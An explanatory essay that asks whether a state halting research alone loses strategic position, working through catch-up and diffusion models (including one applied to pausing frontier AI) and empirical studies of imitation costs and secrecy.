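# Does a state that stops research on a technology by itself lose its strategic position?

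## What is the argument against stopping research alone?

The usual argument against a unilateral halt to research is that the state will fall behind and lose power to whoever carries on. A halt, or moratorium, is a state's decision to stop research on a technology within its borders, for a fixed time or indefinitely, and it is unilateral when the state's rivals haven't promised to do the same. States consider halts when they think a technology is dangerous, such as a weapon that could spread or an organism that could escape. In the United States, the argument about falling behind is now a common reply to proposals to slow the most advanced AI. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject it in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, where they quote several American politicians making it, including Senator Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind China in AI would be behind everywhere.

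Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. A state halts research on a technology.
2. Its rivals continue.
3. The frontier, meaning the best version of the technology that anyone has at a given date, moves past what the halting state has.
4. The halting state either adopts the foreign inventions or does without them.
5. If it does without them, it grows weaker relative to its rivals.

If the state does adopt the technology, it may keep its position, but its own factories and military will then be using the technology it wanted to hold back. An opponent of the halt can therefore argue that the halt will either weaken the state or fail at its purpose. This is the adopt-or-fall-behind dilemma. The argument is logically valid, but whether it should persuade a government depends on how true each step is, and for most of the steps that is a matter of degree.

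### The terms, in one example

Two hypothetical states, Northland and Southland, are developing a microbe that turns farm waste into fuel. A standard tank of Northland's best strain yields 100 litres of fuel a day, and a tank of Southland's yields 80. Northland has been adding ten litres a year, while Southland, which has fewer laboratories, has been adding five. Northland now halts its research because its government fears that the microbe might escape and ruin harvests.

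On that day Northland is the leader (the state at the frontier) and Southland is the follower (the state behind it). The capability gap is the difference in performance between them on one date, here 20 litres. The lag is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. Northland had an 80-litre strain two years ago, so the lag is two years. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped today. At five litres a year Southland would need four years, twice the lag. The lag equals the time a halt would leave before the follower caught up only if the follower improves as fast as the leader once did. A follower that can copy may need much less time.

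Southland draws level with Northland at 100 litres in year four and leads from then on. By year ten it has a 130-litre strain. If Northland has not used foreign strains, it still has its 100-litre strain, which puts it 30 litres and six years behind.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of knowledge about it, from one state to another through any channel, such as journals, trade, emigrating engineers or theft. Adoption is putting a technology invented elsewhere to use at home. If Northland's biologists read every paper from Southland but no Northland tank runs a Southland strain, there is diffusion without adoption. Suppose instead that Northland adopts each new strain two years after Southland has it. In year ten, Northland runs the 120-litre strain of year eight. It is ten litres and two years behind, the same lag in years that Southland had before the halt. But to stay that close,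 Northland has had to run, in tanks all over the country, a microbe more productive than the one it refused to develop.

Strategic position is a state's power relative to its rivals, not its rank in one technology. If Northland can buy cheap fuel from friendly neighbours, a gap of 30 litres may cost it some money without reducing its power. If Southland's navy can refuel from waste in any port while Northland's ships wait for tankers, the same gap may decide a blockade. Step 5 and Schumer's warning both go from rank to power without a supporting reason. The inference may well be right for a given technology, but it needs separate evidence.

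### Knowledge going out and knowledge coming in

Both sides of this debate often assume that "knowledge leaks", which can mean either that Northland's existing knowledge leaks to Southland or that Southland's new knowledge reaches Northland. These two flows have different causes and consequences, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The outward flow of knowledge from Northland affects how fast Southland catches up. If Northland halts its research, what it already knows can keep leaking, but it produces nothing new to leak. Arbel and Tokson think the outward flow in AI is so strong that when a leader speeds up, its competitors often do too. In one of their examples, Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. (Both firms are American, so the case is better evidence that knowledge leaks than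 that it crosses borders between rivals.) If something similar holds for the microbe, then part of Southland's five litres a year comes from Northland's laboratories, and Southland will slow down once it has used up what Northland knew. Step 2 would still be true, because Southland would continue, but more slowly than its record suggests.

Northland's ability to keep up once Southland has passed it depends on how much knowledge flows in from Southland. Little may flow in because Southland keeps its laboratories closed, even if Northland has published everything. Or Northland's biologists may have left for other work, so that nobody at home understands a Southland strain when a sample turns up. A state is worst off when much of its knowledge leaks out and little comes in, because it has helped its rival and gets little in return. It loses little by halting if little leaks out and much comes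 in.

Technologies differ greatly in how long a lead lasts. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the finest patterns on computer chips. They attribute this to industrial capacity, enormous investment and manufacturing know-how that nobody has written down. Because such technologies spread slowly, a state that halts while ahead will keep its lead for a long time, but if it halts long enough to fall behind, it will have trouble catching up. A lead in a technology such as a microbe that multiplies in a flask would be among the shortest.

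### Halts, bans and slowdowns

Northland could restrict the microbe in ways other than a halt on research, and the risks would differ.

A ban on using the microbe still lets Northland's laboratories do research, so Northland still knows how to make the best strain. If it changes its mind, it needs only the time to build and fill new tanks. The risks are that delay and whatever Northland fails to learn by never running the microbe at scale.

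A ban on testing, such as a ban on open-air trials, allows research to continue until a design needs to be tested. Northland would then have designs that it cannot fully trust. How much this weakens Northland depends on how well calculation and laboratory work can replace a trial.

If Northland halts research, it can keep running its existing tanks and even import better strains, but it develops no new strains and gradually loses its specialists. The outcome in step 5 follows automatically only if Northland also forbids adoption. A halt with an end date also exposes Northland less, because after two years Southland has 90 litres and Northland still leads with its old 100.

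If a state slows its research instead of stopping, whether its rival catches up depends on the pace it keeps. If Northland cuts its pace from ten litres a year to five, it matches Southland's pace, and its lead stays at 20 litres for as long as Southland doesn't speed up. If Northland cuts to three, Southland gains two litres a year and draws level in year ten, instead of year four under a full halt. A leader can therefore slow down a good deal before step 3 comes true, but a state that is level with its rival or behind it doesn't have that room.

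### Drexler, Joy and Bostrom

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book on nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, K. Eric Drexler warned that small machines able to copy themselves might out-compete living things and destroy the biosphere. He thought one country could not solve this problem by stopping its own research, because others would carry on and take the lead. He proposed defences instead, including a kind of immune system for the biosphere made of nanomachines.

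Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, drew a different conclusion from the same dangers in an essay for Wired (2000). He thought Drexler's immune system would itself be extremely dangerous, since it might attack the biosphere. The only realistic course he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. Joy mostly wanted a joint halt. He wrote of what people could give up if they agreed as a species, feared an arms race if they did not, and wanted verification on an unprecedented scale. He also admitted that verification would be harder than it had been for nuclear weapons, whose tests were easy to detect and released radioactivity that monitors could measure. Research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics does not divide clearly into military and commercial work. A state considering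 stopping alone may therefore never learn whether step 2 is true.

Yet the precedent that gave Joy most hope was unilateral. The United States gave up biological weapons without preconditions. By his account, the weapons would take enormous effort to create but rogue nations or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the United States was safer not creating them. This reasoning covers only the spread of a technology from the state that develops it to others. It gives Northland a good reason to stop if Southland could get the strain only from Northland. The reason is much weaker if Southland can breed the strain by itself, and it doesn't address what Northland should do about a strain that Southland has already bred. Critics responded quickly. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which appeared online that May, called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic.

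Joy also gave a reason to be wary of how states use step 2. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb started because they feared that Hitler would get one. After Germany surrendered, some of them felt that the work should perhaps stop, but it continued. Joy thought this was mainly because of momentum.

The argument's general premise comes from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that had circulated in draft since 2007. Under his "technological completion conjecture", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If nobody pursues a capability directly, it will come by an indirect route, or general progress will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom treated the conjecture as a substantive claim,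 which would be false if some possible capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people could develop one but never did, even though science went on.

The conjecture is a weaker premise against a halt than it looks, because it contains no dates and states compete over years and decades. It also concerns what people will be able to do, and Bostrom noted that having a capability does not imply using it. When he restated the conjecture in 2014, he also denied that it supports what he called the futility objection, the claim that blocking research is pointless because somebody will do it anyway. Even if a technology is bound to arrive, it matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. In the example, the 130-litre strain appears in year ten, but it would have appeared in year three if Northland had kept up its old pace. The seven-year delay may help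 Northland a lot if its scientists use the time to work on a way to kill escaped microbes, and very little otherwise.

Bostrom also observed that scientists raise the futility objection against funding cuts but almost never against increases, although it should apply to both. If researchers abroad will do the work anyway, extra money at home is wasted too. He suggested that national self-interest might justify the double standard. Suppose a technology brings a benefit B to the country that invents it and does a larger harm H to everybody. A government that is sure others will develop the technology expects to suffer H either way, so it may as well develop the technology itself and gain B.

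This argument depends on certainty that others will develop the technology. Suppose developing it brings the state a benefit B, the technology does the state harm H whoever develops it, and others will develop it with probability p if the state refrains. Developing is then worth B − H and refraining is worth −pH, so developing is better only if B > (1 − p)H. If the harm is twenty times the benefit and p is 0.9, (1 − p)H equals 2B and the state does better to refrain. Developing becomes the better choice only when p is above 0.95.

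This sum leaves out rivalry. Let L be the state's loss of power if only its rival has the technology. Refraining is then worth −p(H + L), and developing is better if B + pL > (1 − p)H. In the same case, if L is only twice B, the left-hand side is 2.8B and the state should now develop the technology. The sum still assumes that the harm is the same whoever develops the technology, and it ignores delay. A state considering stopping alone therefore needs at least a rough estimate of L.

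### What the answer turns on

That loss depends on four quantities. The first is the speed of adoption. In year ten, Northland was ten litres behind if it adopted Southland's strains after a two-year delay, and 30 behind if it never adopted them. The second is the cost of adoption. Northland could take up every new strain and still grow weaker if licences, spies or a standing corps of biologists cost as much as the fuel was worth. The third is how fast the rival would progress with nothing to learn from abroad. If Southland managed one litre a year by itself, it would need twenty years to draw level, so Northland could halt for five or ten years without falling behind. The fourth is how much power a state loses for each year that it is behind. Where that is close to nothing, as for a Northland with friendly neighbours and cheap fuel, even slow and expensive adoption does its position little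 harm.

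## How far behind does a state fall if it stops inventing but keeps adopting?

One simple model applies to a leader that stops research, both before and after its rival passes it. Each month or year, a follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its capability, and diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share, δ (the diffusion rate), of the capability gap, G. The follower therefore improves at a rate of a + δG.

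### While the halted state is still ahead

The economist Gan (2026) uses this model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to work out how long a country could pause frontier AI before a rival overtook it. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the speed of the follower's progress. The follower's own research closes the gap by the same amount every month. Diffusion closes a share of the remaining gap, so it contributes less each month as the follower runs out of things to learn from the leader. By the end, the follower is catching up at little more than the speed of its own research.

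The gap reaches zero after a time T:

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

Here G₀ is the gap on the day of the halt, and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio u is the follower's progress from learning from the leader divided by its progress from its own discoveries, both measured on that day. If u is 4, the follower learns four units from the leader for every unit it discovers.

Gan compares T with the raw lead, which is the time the follower would need if it kept up the speed it had on the day of the halt. That is G₀/(a + δG₀), and it equals the lag if the follower was keeping pace with the leader until then. Dividing T by the raw lead gives

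(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

This ratio is 1 for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, and it rises without limit as the follower depends more on diffusion.

With a lead of six months and a u of about 3.9, the ratio is 4.9 × 1.59/3.9, or 2.0, so the follower needs twelve months to catch up. The extra six months arise because the follower slows down as the gap narrows. If the gap starts at 100 units, the follower gains 16.6 units a month on the day of the halt, 13.2 through diffusion and 3.4 through its own research. At that speed it would catch up in month six. By then, however, it has slowed to 7.5 units a month and still has 31 units to go, and by month twelve it is gaining only 3.4 units a month.

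The microbe example changes in the same way. When Northland halted, Southland was 20 litres behind and adding five a year, so it seemed to need four years to catch up. Suppose that four of those five litres came from Northland's laboratories and one from Southland's own. Diffusion then closes a fifth of the gap each year, u is 4, and Southland needs eight years. It would need twenty only if nothing more leaked out of Northland after the halt, which is unlikely because Northland's old strains and papers would still exist.

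### What the twelve months rest on

For AI, the twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve. Gan works backwards from the twelve months to the amount of diffusion that would produce them, using a fuller version of the model in which research speeds up as AI improves and chips accumulate. The follower starts six months behind, closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion.

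Gan acknowledges not having measured the 81% diffusion share. It follows from assuming a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, so it can't also serve as evidence for the twelve months. The figure is also sensitive to the assumed lead. With the simple formula, a lead of four months would imply a diffusion share of 94%, and a lead of eight months would imply 58%.

The same assumption makes the follower very weak. At the same capability and date, its own research runs at 13% of the leader's full-speed pace. In the model, that is the pace the leader itself would manage with 1.7% of its compute, meaning its chips and the data centres that house them. Anyone who credits the follower with more than that should expect a shorter catch-up time. Gan works out several stronger followers, all of them six months behind when the leader stops:

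| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | none | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 (same compute as the leader) | none | 4.4 months |

The last follower starts six months behind the leader but catches up in about 4.4 months. It has to repeat the leader's past six months of work, but it has today's chips, which the leader lacked at the time. That work would take about five months at today's research capacity, and the follower's capacity grows as it works. This follower learns nothing from the leader, so any diffusion would shorten the time further. In this case, how long the halting state has before its rival catches up depends mostly on how good the rival is at research, and much less on the size of the halting state's lead.

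For any single follower, less diffusion means a longer catch-up time. The table does not show that secrecy shortens a lead, because it compares different followers, and those with less diffusion have more research of their own to make up for it. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, Gan finds that a 10% cut in the diffusion rate adds about 0.6 months, and so does a 10% cut in the follower's own research. In the fuller model, halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months. A state that plans to halt could therefore gain some time by guarding what it already has, though Gan does not model what that would cost or whether it would work.

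The leader's position also weakens over time when the gap stays the same, because the follower can close it faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which speeds up the follower's own research each year. If both countries paused together for a year and the follower then resumed research alone, it would need 8.6 months to close the gap. After a two-year pause, it would need 5.7 months.

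### If the leader slows down without stopping

Let the leader keep moving at a steady speed v. Each month the gap grows by v and shrinks by a + δG, so it drifts towards the size at which these balance:

G = (v − a)/δ

If v is at least a, this resting point is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. If v is below a, the follower overtakes if both go on long enough. The leader has to match only what the follower discovers by itself, because diffusion can bring a follower up to the leader but not past it.

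This makes slowing down look safer than it did when Southland was assumed to gain a fixed five litres a year. Under that assumption, Northland lost its lead in year ten if it cut its pace from ten litres a year to three. If four of Southland's five litres come from diffusion, the same cut shrinks the gap from 20 litres towards ten, where it levels off because Southland has less to learn as it gets closer. Northland could slow to one litre a year and still keep a lead, though that lead would shrink towards zero. At half a litre a year, it would lose the lead after eleven years, compared with eight under a full halt.

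Even if nobody overtakes it, a leader that slows enough for the gap to shrink has less time to halt later before a rival catches up. Once the gap is down to ten litres, a full halt would give Northland five and a half years before Southland drew level, rather than eight. Gan makes the same point about AI.

In Gan's calibration, a leader moving at full speed uses half of its compute to make its models more capable. It could cut this share to 0.86% of its compute and still keep its lead indefinitely. At 0.5%, in a case where a quarter of the compute goes to safety research, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. The minimum is so low partly because the follower is so weak and partly because of an assumption that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. A leader that needs to move at 13% of its full speed therefore needs only 1.7% (13% squared) of its usual research compute.

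The minimum share of compute that the leader must keep in capability research rises steeply with the follower's strength. By the same formula, the leader would have to keep about 9% there if the follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace, and 25% if it runs at 71%. Against a follower with equal research capacity, the minimum is the full 50%, and the leader can't slow down at all without eventually losing its lead. So the claim that a leader has a great deal of room to slow down depends on the follower's relative research pace, which is unmeasured and which the twelve-month figure also depends on.

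### After the rival has passed

In Gan's model, a follower that overtakes the leader no longer benefits from diffusion and advances only at the speed of its own research, so a state that loses the lead can regain it. In the calibration, a leader that pauses for 36 months while its rival continues loses the lead after 12 months, but it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. After restarting, it makes progress in under four months that would have taken 18 at the start, because it has three years' worth of additional chips. This result rests on the generous assumption that the state keeps buying chips at the old rate while forbidding the research that uses many of them, and that its researchers are ready on the day of the restart.

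Suppose that the state doesn't restart, and only adopts what the rival invents. Gan does not solve this case, but the rule for a slowing leader covers it once the two states swap roles. The rival is now the leader and moves at speed v. The halted state does no research, so its a is zero and its only progress is δG. The gap grows by v a year, shrinks by δG, and comes to rest at

G = v/δ

Dividing the gap by the frontier's speed, v, gives a lag of 1/δ years, where δ is the adoption rate. An adoption rate of 50% a year leaves the state two years behind in the long run, and a rate of 10% leaves it ten years behind. A faster rival opens a wider gap in performance but does not put the state more years behind. If δ is zero, the gap grows by v every year.

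Here δ measures how fast technology flows into the state, not out of it. This rate may fall during a halt as specialists leave, and the state would then settle further behind the frontier.

For Northland, start the clock on the day Southland draws level, and let Southland add five litres a year from then on:

| Northland's adoption rate | Gap after ten years | Gap in the long run | Lag in the long run |
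|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 10 litres | 10 litres | 2 years |
| 20% a year | 22 litres | 25 litres | 5 years |
| 10% a year | 32 litres | 50 litres | 10 years |
| 5% a year | 39 litres | 100 litres | 20 years |
| 0 | 50 litres | no limit | no limit |

The first row shows a Northland that adopts each new strain two years late. In the fourth row, Northland adopts at 5% a year. The gap eventually stops growing, but after ten years Northland is 39 litres behind, compared with 50 if it had adopted nothing. Slow adoption is therefore not much better than none in a rivalry that may reach a crisis within a decade.

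The gaps in the table apply if Southland needs no help from Northland. If four of Southland's five litres of yearly progress depended on Northland's research, Southland would advance by only one litre a year once it leads. Every gap would then be a fifth of the figure shown, though the lags would stay the same. A state that halts therefore falls less far behind in performance if its rival relied on its research, because the halt also slows the frontier.

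Adoption also matters for the way back. Suppose Northland gives up its halt after settling ten litres behind, and its laboratories return at once to ten litres a year while it goes on adopting at 50%. It draws level with Southland in about a year and a half. If it had adopted nothing and was 30 litres behind, it would gain five litres a year on Southland and need six years. (A state that never resumes research doesn't draw level in this model, even if its rival stops too, because it only ever closes a share of what is left.)

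### When the frontier grows by a percentage

Many technologies improve by a percentage each year rather than by a fixed amount. Nelson and Phelps (1966) analyzed this case in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, a paper about education. They thought better-educated managers and farmers adopt new techniques sooner because they can judge which ones are promising, and cited the record of American agriculture as evidence.

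They offered two models of the delay. In the first, the technology in use is the frontier of some years ago, and more education shortens the wait. They found this unsatisfactory because people should adopt new techniques faster when those techniques are more profitable. In the second, which matters here, the technology in use moves towards the frontier at a rate of φ times the gap. If the frontier grows at rate λ, the technology in use settles at a fraction φ/(φ + λ) of the frontier.

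With the frontier growing at 5% a year and an adoption rate of 10%, the state settles at 10/15, or two thirds, of the frontier. It is then about eight years behind, because a frontier growing at 5% takes about eight years to grow by half. A state that starts level with the frontier falls towards this level gradually and is at 74% after ten years. If the frontier grew at 10% instead, the state would settle at only half of it but would be about seven years behind, so a state can be further behind in performance while being fewer years behind.

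Once the state has settled into its position behind the frontier, it improves as fast as the frontier does. In Nelson and Phelps's model, more education raises the level at which the state settles but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. This is encouraging for a state under a halt, because giving up invention would cause a one-time drop of a third in its level of technology without slowing its long-run growth.

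The model gives only limited support for a halt. Nelson and Phelps studied the gap between known techniques and common practice, not between two rival states, and they called both models "excessively simple". They assumed that the frontier advances on its own at a constant rate and that the adoption rate stays constant unless education changes, but government policy can also lower the adoption rate. In the calibrated growth model of *Catching up and falling behind*, policies that let foreign technology in speed up growth far more than subsidies to human capital do, and a country that reverses those policies grows slowly for a decade and ends up permanently poorer.

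### Adoption that cannot keep up

In the second Nelson-Phelps model, a state's growth rate rises without limit the further behind it is. With an adoption rate of 10%, a state at one tenth of the frontier would grow by 90% a year through adoption alone. That seems unlikely for a state so far from having the machines, suppliers and skills that the newest technology depends on.

In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) apply the Nelson-Phelps model to countries and compare it with logistic diffusion. Let c be the adoption rate and R the state's level as a fraction of the leader's. In the Nelson-Phelps model, diffusion adds c(1/R − 1) to the state's growth rate. In the logistic model it adds c(1 − R), which can never exceed c. With c at 10% a year, a state at one tenth of the leader's level gains 9% a year instead of 90%. A state that is far behind still has more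 to learn, but distant technologies are harder to adopt, which limits how much diffusion adds to its growth.

If a state does no research of its own and the frontier grows at rate g, the outcome now depends on whether c is larger than g. If c is larger, the state's level settles at 1 − g/c of the frontier. With c at 10% and g at 5%, as before, that is one half, or about 14 years behind, compared with two thirds and eight years in the Nelson-Phelps version. If c is smaller, the state keeps improving, but more slowly than the frontier, so its level as a fraction of the frontier falls towards zero.

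A government would have trouble finding out in time which version it was facing. Suppose the frontier grows at 5% a year, the adoption rate is 4%, and the state starts level. Its position as a share of the frontier would be:

| Years since it was level | Nelson-Phelps diffusion | Logistic diffusion | No adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 66% | 61% |
| 20 | 54% | 47% | 37% |
| 50 | 45% | 24% | 8% |
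| Long run | 44% | 0 | 0 |

After ten years the two versions differ by about one percentage point, because their equations are almost the same for a state near the frontier. Their results differ substantially only when the state is already well behind. Tolerable results in the first decade of a halt are therefore weak evidence that the next few decades will be tolerable.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They measured total factor productivity, roughly how much a country produces from a given amount of capital and labour, and used average years of schooling to stand for the ability to innovate and adopt. They estimated a general equation that includes both versions as special cases, and the estimate favoured the logistic one. It also implied that a country needed an average of about 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow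 faster than that of the United States, the leader in their sample. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

The record of 22 out of 27 is less impressive than it sounds, because Benhabib and Spiegel derived the threshold from the same data and say the comparison isn't a formal test. Statistical support for the logistic version is also weak. It is significant at the 10% level in their main estimates, but not when they use average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960.

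The result could still apply to a rich state that halts one line of research, although no country likely to lead in an advanced technology is anywhere near the threshold. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. General schooling is a poor guide to whether a country has enough people who understand one particular technology, so a halt could push a well-educated country below the threshold in a single field while its universities did well in every other. The test is again whether adoption in that field can run faster than the frontier grows. This is a modest demand in a field that improves by 5% a year, but a severe one in a field that doubles every year.

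### Dearer copying, and states that choose to fall back

So far, this section has assumed that adoption costs nothing. In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin 1997), followers pay for what they copy. They gain on leaders because copying is cheaper than inventing over some range, but they slow down because the cost of copying tends to rise as less remains to copy. This slowdown resembles Gan's fading diffusion, except that a follower can copy faster by spending more.

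Benhabib and Spiegel restate the cost of copying as one that rises with R^σ, where R is the follower's level relative to the leader's. In this version, a follower doesn't keep falling further behind forever, because copying gets cheaper as the gap widens. Closing the last part of the gap is expensive, however. To stay at 90% of the frontier instead of 50%, a follower must spend 1.8 times as much on copying, in proportion to what it already has, if σ is 1, and 3.2 times as much if σ is 2.

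When copying stops being cheaper than inventing, an ordinary follower can start inventing, but a state that has halted research must either pay the higher price of copying or accept a larger gap. The halt will therefore cost most if the state insists on staying close behind the leader. If it is content to be several years behind, it can copy cheaply.

Some states may prefer to be behind even without a halt. Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2014), in *Catch-up and Fall-back through Innovation and Imitation*, model economies that divide their investment between inventing and imitating, where imitation yields more the further an economy is from the frontier. Some economies innovate, and the others imitate and end up at a constant fraction of the frontier. An imitator that starts below this fraction catches up to it, and one that starts above it lets itself fall back, because it benefits more from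 imitating others' inventions than from paying to stay close to the frontier.

The model partly supports the case for a halt, since an advanced economy in it can give up inventing and be better off. But imitators in the model never reach the frontier, because the effort isn't worth it, so the remaining gap is permanent. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* finds a similar pattern in country data, with strong diffusion but no full convergence, and attributes the lasting differences in productivity to geography and institutions.

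"Better off" here refers to an economy that weighs its growth against its spending on research and copying. At 70% of the frontier, such an economy loses only the missing 30% of performance. A state with a hostile rival may lose more, and would then want to stay closer to the frontier than its economy alone would justify, even though copying is most expensive there.

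## How much does copying cost, and can the inventor prevent it?

Copying an invention is usually cheaper than making it, though often not by much. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that he and two other economists, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, made the first measurements of the difference in 1981. They collected figures from firms in the north-eastern United States on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitators spent 65% as much as the innovator and took 70% as long, counting from the start of applied research to the day the product went on sale.

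The cost of copying varied widely between products. For about half of them, it was either below 40% or above 90% of the cost of inventing. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copy was no better than the original. In many of these cases, the innovator knew more about the field from years of making related products, and its patents did not reveal that knowledge.

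For 14 of the 48 products, no imitator had yet appeared, so their figures are the innovators' own estimates. All 48 cases concern legal copying by firms in one country, where the firms could hire from the same universities and buy from the same suppliers. A state copying from a hostile rival can steal, but it may not be able to hire from the rival's universities or buy from its suppliers.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, covered far more ground with a cruder method. They asked 650 research managers, in 130 lines of business, what it would typically cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to affect the market. This table counts industries by their median answer, for the 127 that gave one:

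| Cost of duplication, as a share of the innovator's research and development cost | Typical unpatented product | Major unpatented product | Major patented product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 67 | 18 | 5 |
| 51–75% | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| 76–100% | 15 | 40 | 63 |
| More than 100% | 5 | 7 | 30 |
| Timely duplication not possible | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Major innovations cost more to copy than ordinary ones, and a state worried about its power will mostly want to copy major ones. The column for patented products matters less between rival states, because a government can ignore a rival's patents and use the information published in them. The firms Mansfield studied thought patents would have made two of their unpatented products cheaper and quicker to copy, because the firms would have had to publish what they were keeping secret.

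These are managers' opinions, and managers in the same industry disagreed so much that the cost differences between industries are not statistically significant at the 1% level. The managers rated guided missiles among the few products that were very expensive to copy despite weak patent protection. Levin and colleagues presumed that these products were so complex that taking one apart was costly in itself.

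### What a copier is spared

Part of an inventor's spending goes to finding out whether the invention is possible. A copier who already knows that it works avoids this expense. The 65% average may understate the saving, because it is based only on products that reached the market and excludes what innovators lost on projects that never did.

The copier also avoids some of the design work, depending on how much of the original it can observe. It can take a product apart, read publications, hire people or steal drawings. The managers Levin surveyed rated taking products apart at 4.8 on a seven-point scale for learning about a rival's products, but only 4.1 for learning about its manufacturing processes, which usually stay inside the factory.

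Tacit know-how, meaning what engineers and workers can do but have not written down and perhaps could not, is much harder to get. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a US National Academies panel report on which kinds of research the Soviet Union could exploit, distinguished scientific results, which spread easily, from the practical "recipe" for making something. People usually learn a recipe by working for a long time beside someone who knows it, rather than from a document or a short conversation. A copier who can't do that has to repeat much of the inventor's trial and error.

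The copier must also buy its own tools, build its own factory and test the output, because its materials and machines differ from the inventor's. Mansfield's figures include plant, equipment and the start of production, which is one reason the average saving looks modest. Suppose an innovator spent 100, half of it on these items, and the imitator also spent 50 on them. If the copy cost 65 in total, the imitator spent 15 on research and design instead of 50, so it saved 70% on that work but 35% overall.

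Each part's share of the cost depends on the technology. If Northland obtains a flask of Southland's best microbe, it has the design, and the microbe multiplies by itself. Northland already has tanks, so the remaining work is mostly testing. A buyer with a complete jet engine and a full set of drawings would still have to learn the metallurgy and build the factory.

The cost of copying also depends on who is copying. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield found that Japanese firms tended to develop new products faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when they built on technology from outside the firm. Japanese firms had become good at using other people's inventions, and a state that has always led may lack that skill.

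### How soon rivals find out

In 1985, Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly rivals learned their secrets. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of what it was and how it worked generally leaked within about a year. Copying an invention takes longer than learning how it works. In most of the industries that Levin and colleagues surveyed, managers thought duplicating a major innovation would take one to three years.

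Suppose an invention takes five years from the start of research to launch, and a copy takes 70% as long, or three and a half years. A rival that starts when the details leak, a year after launch, finishes four and a half years behind the inventor. In the previous section's adoption model, that delay corresponds to closing about 22% of the gap each year. The delay is shorter if the rival can start with less information. If the inventor commits to the project at the end of the first year, and the rival hears of it 15 months later and can begin from that news alone, the rival finishes nine months behind. A state that has stopped its research may hear the news just as early, but acting on it then would mean doing the research it has forbidden.

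Later work using citations finds lags closer to the longer figure. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long firms took to cite one another. The most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. A citation usually means somebody has used an idea, so these lags don't contradict Mansfield's finding that rivals hear of new developments within a year or so.

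### What protects an invention

Levin's managers also rated the ways of protecting the advantage that an innovation gives, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective):

| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Getting better with production experience | 5.0 | 5.1 |
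| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Patents protected inventions well only in a few industries, especially drugs, where it is easy to show that two molecules are identical. Secrecy worked better for processes than for products, because customers can examine the products they buy.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, returned to the question with US Census surveys from 2008 to 2015. Firms again said patents played a minor role, and consistently rated them below trade secrets. About 95% of firms said that patents on inventions were not important to them, but most firms have nothing to patent. Fewer than 2% of firms patent, and they account for over 90% of private research spending. The newer surveys are therefore stronger evidence about firms in general, which think little of patents, than about firms at the frontier.

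Being first and gaining experience, two of the strongest protections in the table, work without preventing copying, because the innovator has moved on by the time the copy appears. The 1982 panel made a similar argument about the Soviet Union when it preferred "security by accomplishment" to security through secrecy. A leading state that stops research gives up this protection. It still has its secrets, but secrecy scores lower, and lower still for anything the state sells or an enemy can capture.

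### Are modern weapons harder to copy?

Evidence from firms that copy shampoo or transistors may not apply to states that copy fighter aircraft. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that imitation has lost most of its advantage. They were challenging a common assumption in international relations that hardware spreads easily. Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars they quote as making that assumption, later replied in the same journal.

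In their account, copying beats inventing only if the copier can acquire the necessary industrial base fairly easily and the inventor's know-how spreads quickly. Complexity makes both less likely. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 runs on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. The knowledge of how to find and fix these faults is spread across thousands of people, so a copier can't get all of it from a single defector or stolen file.

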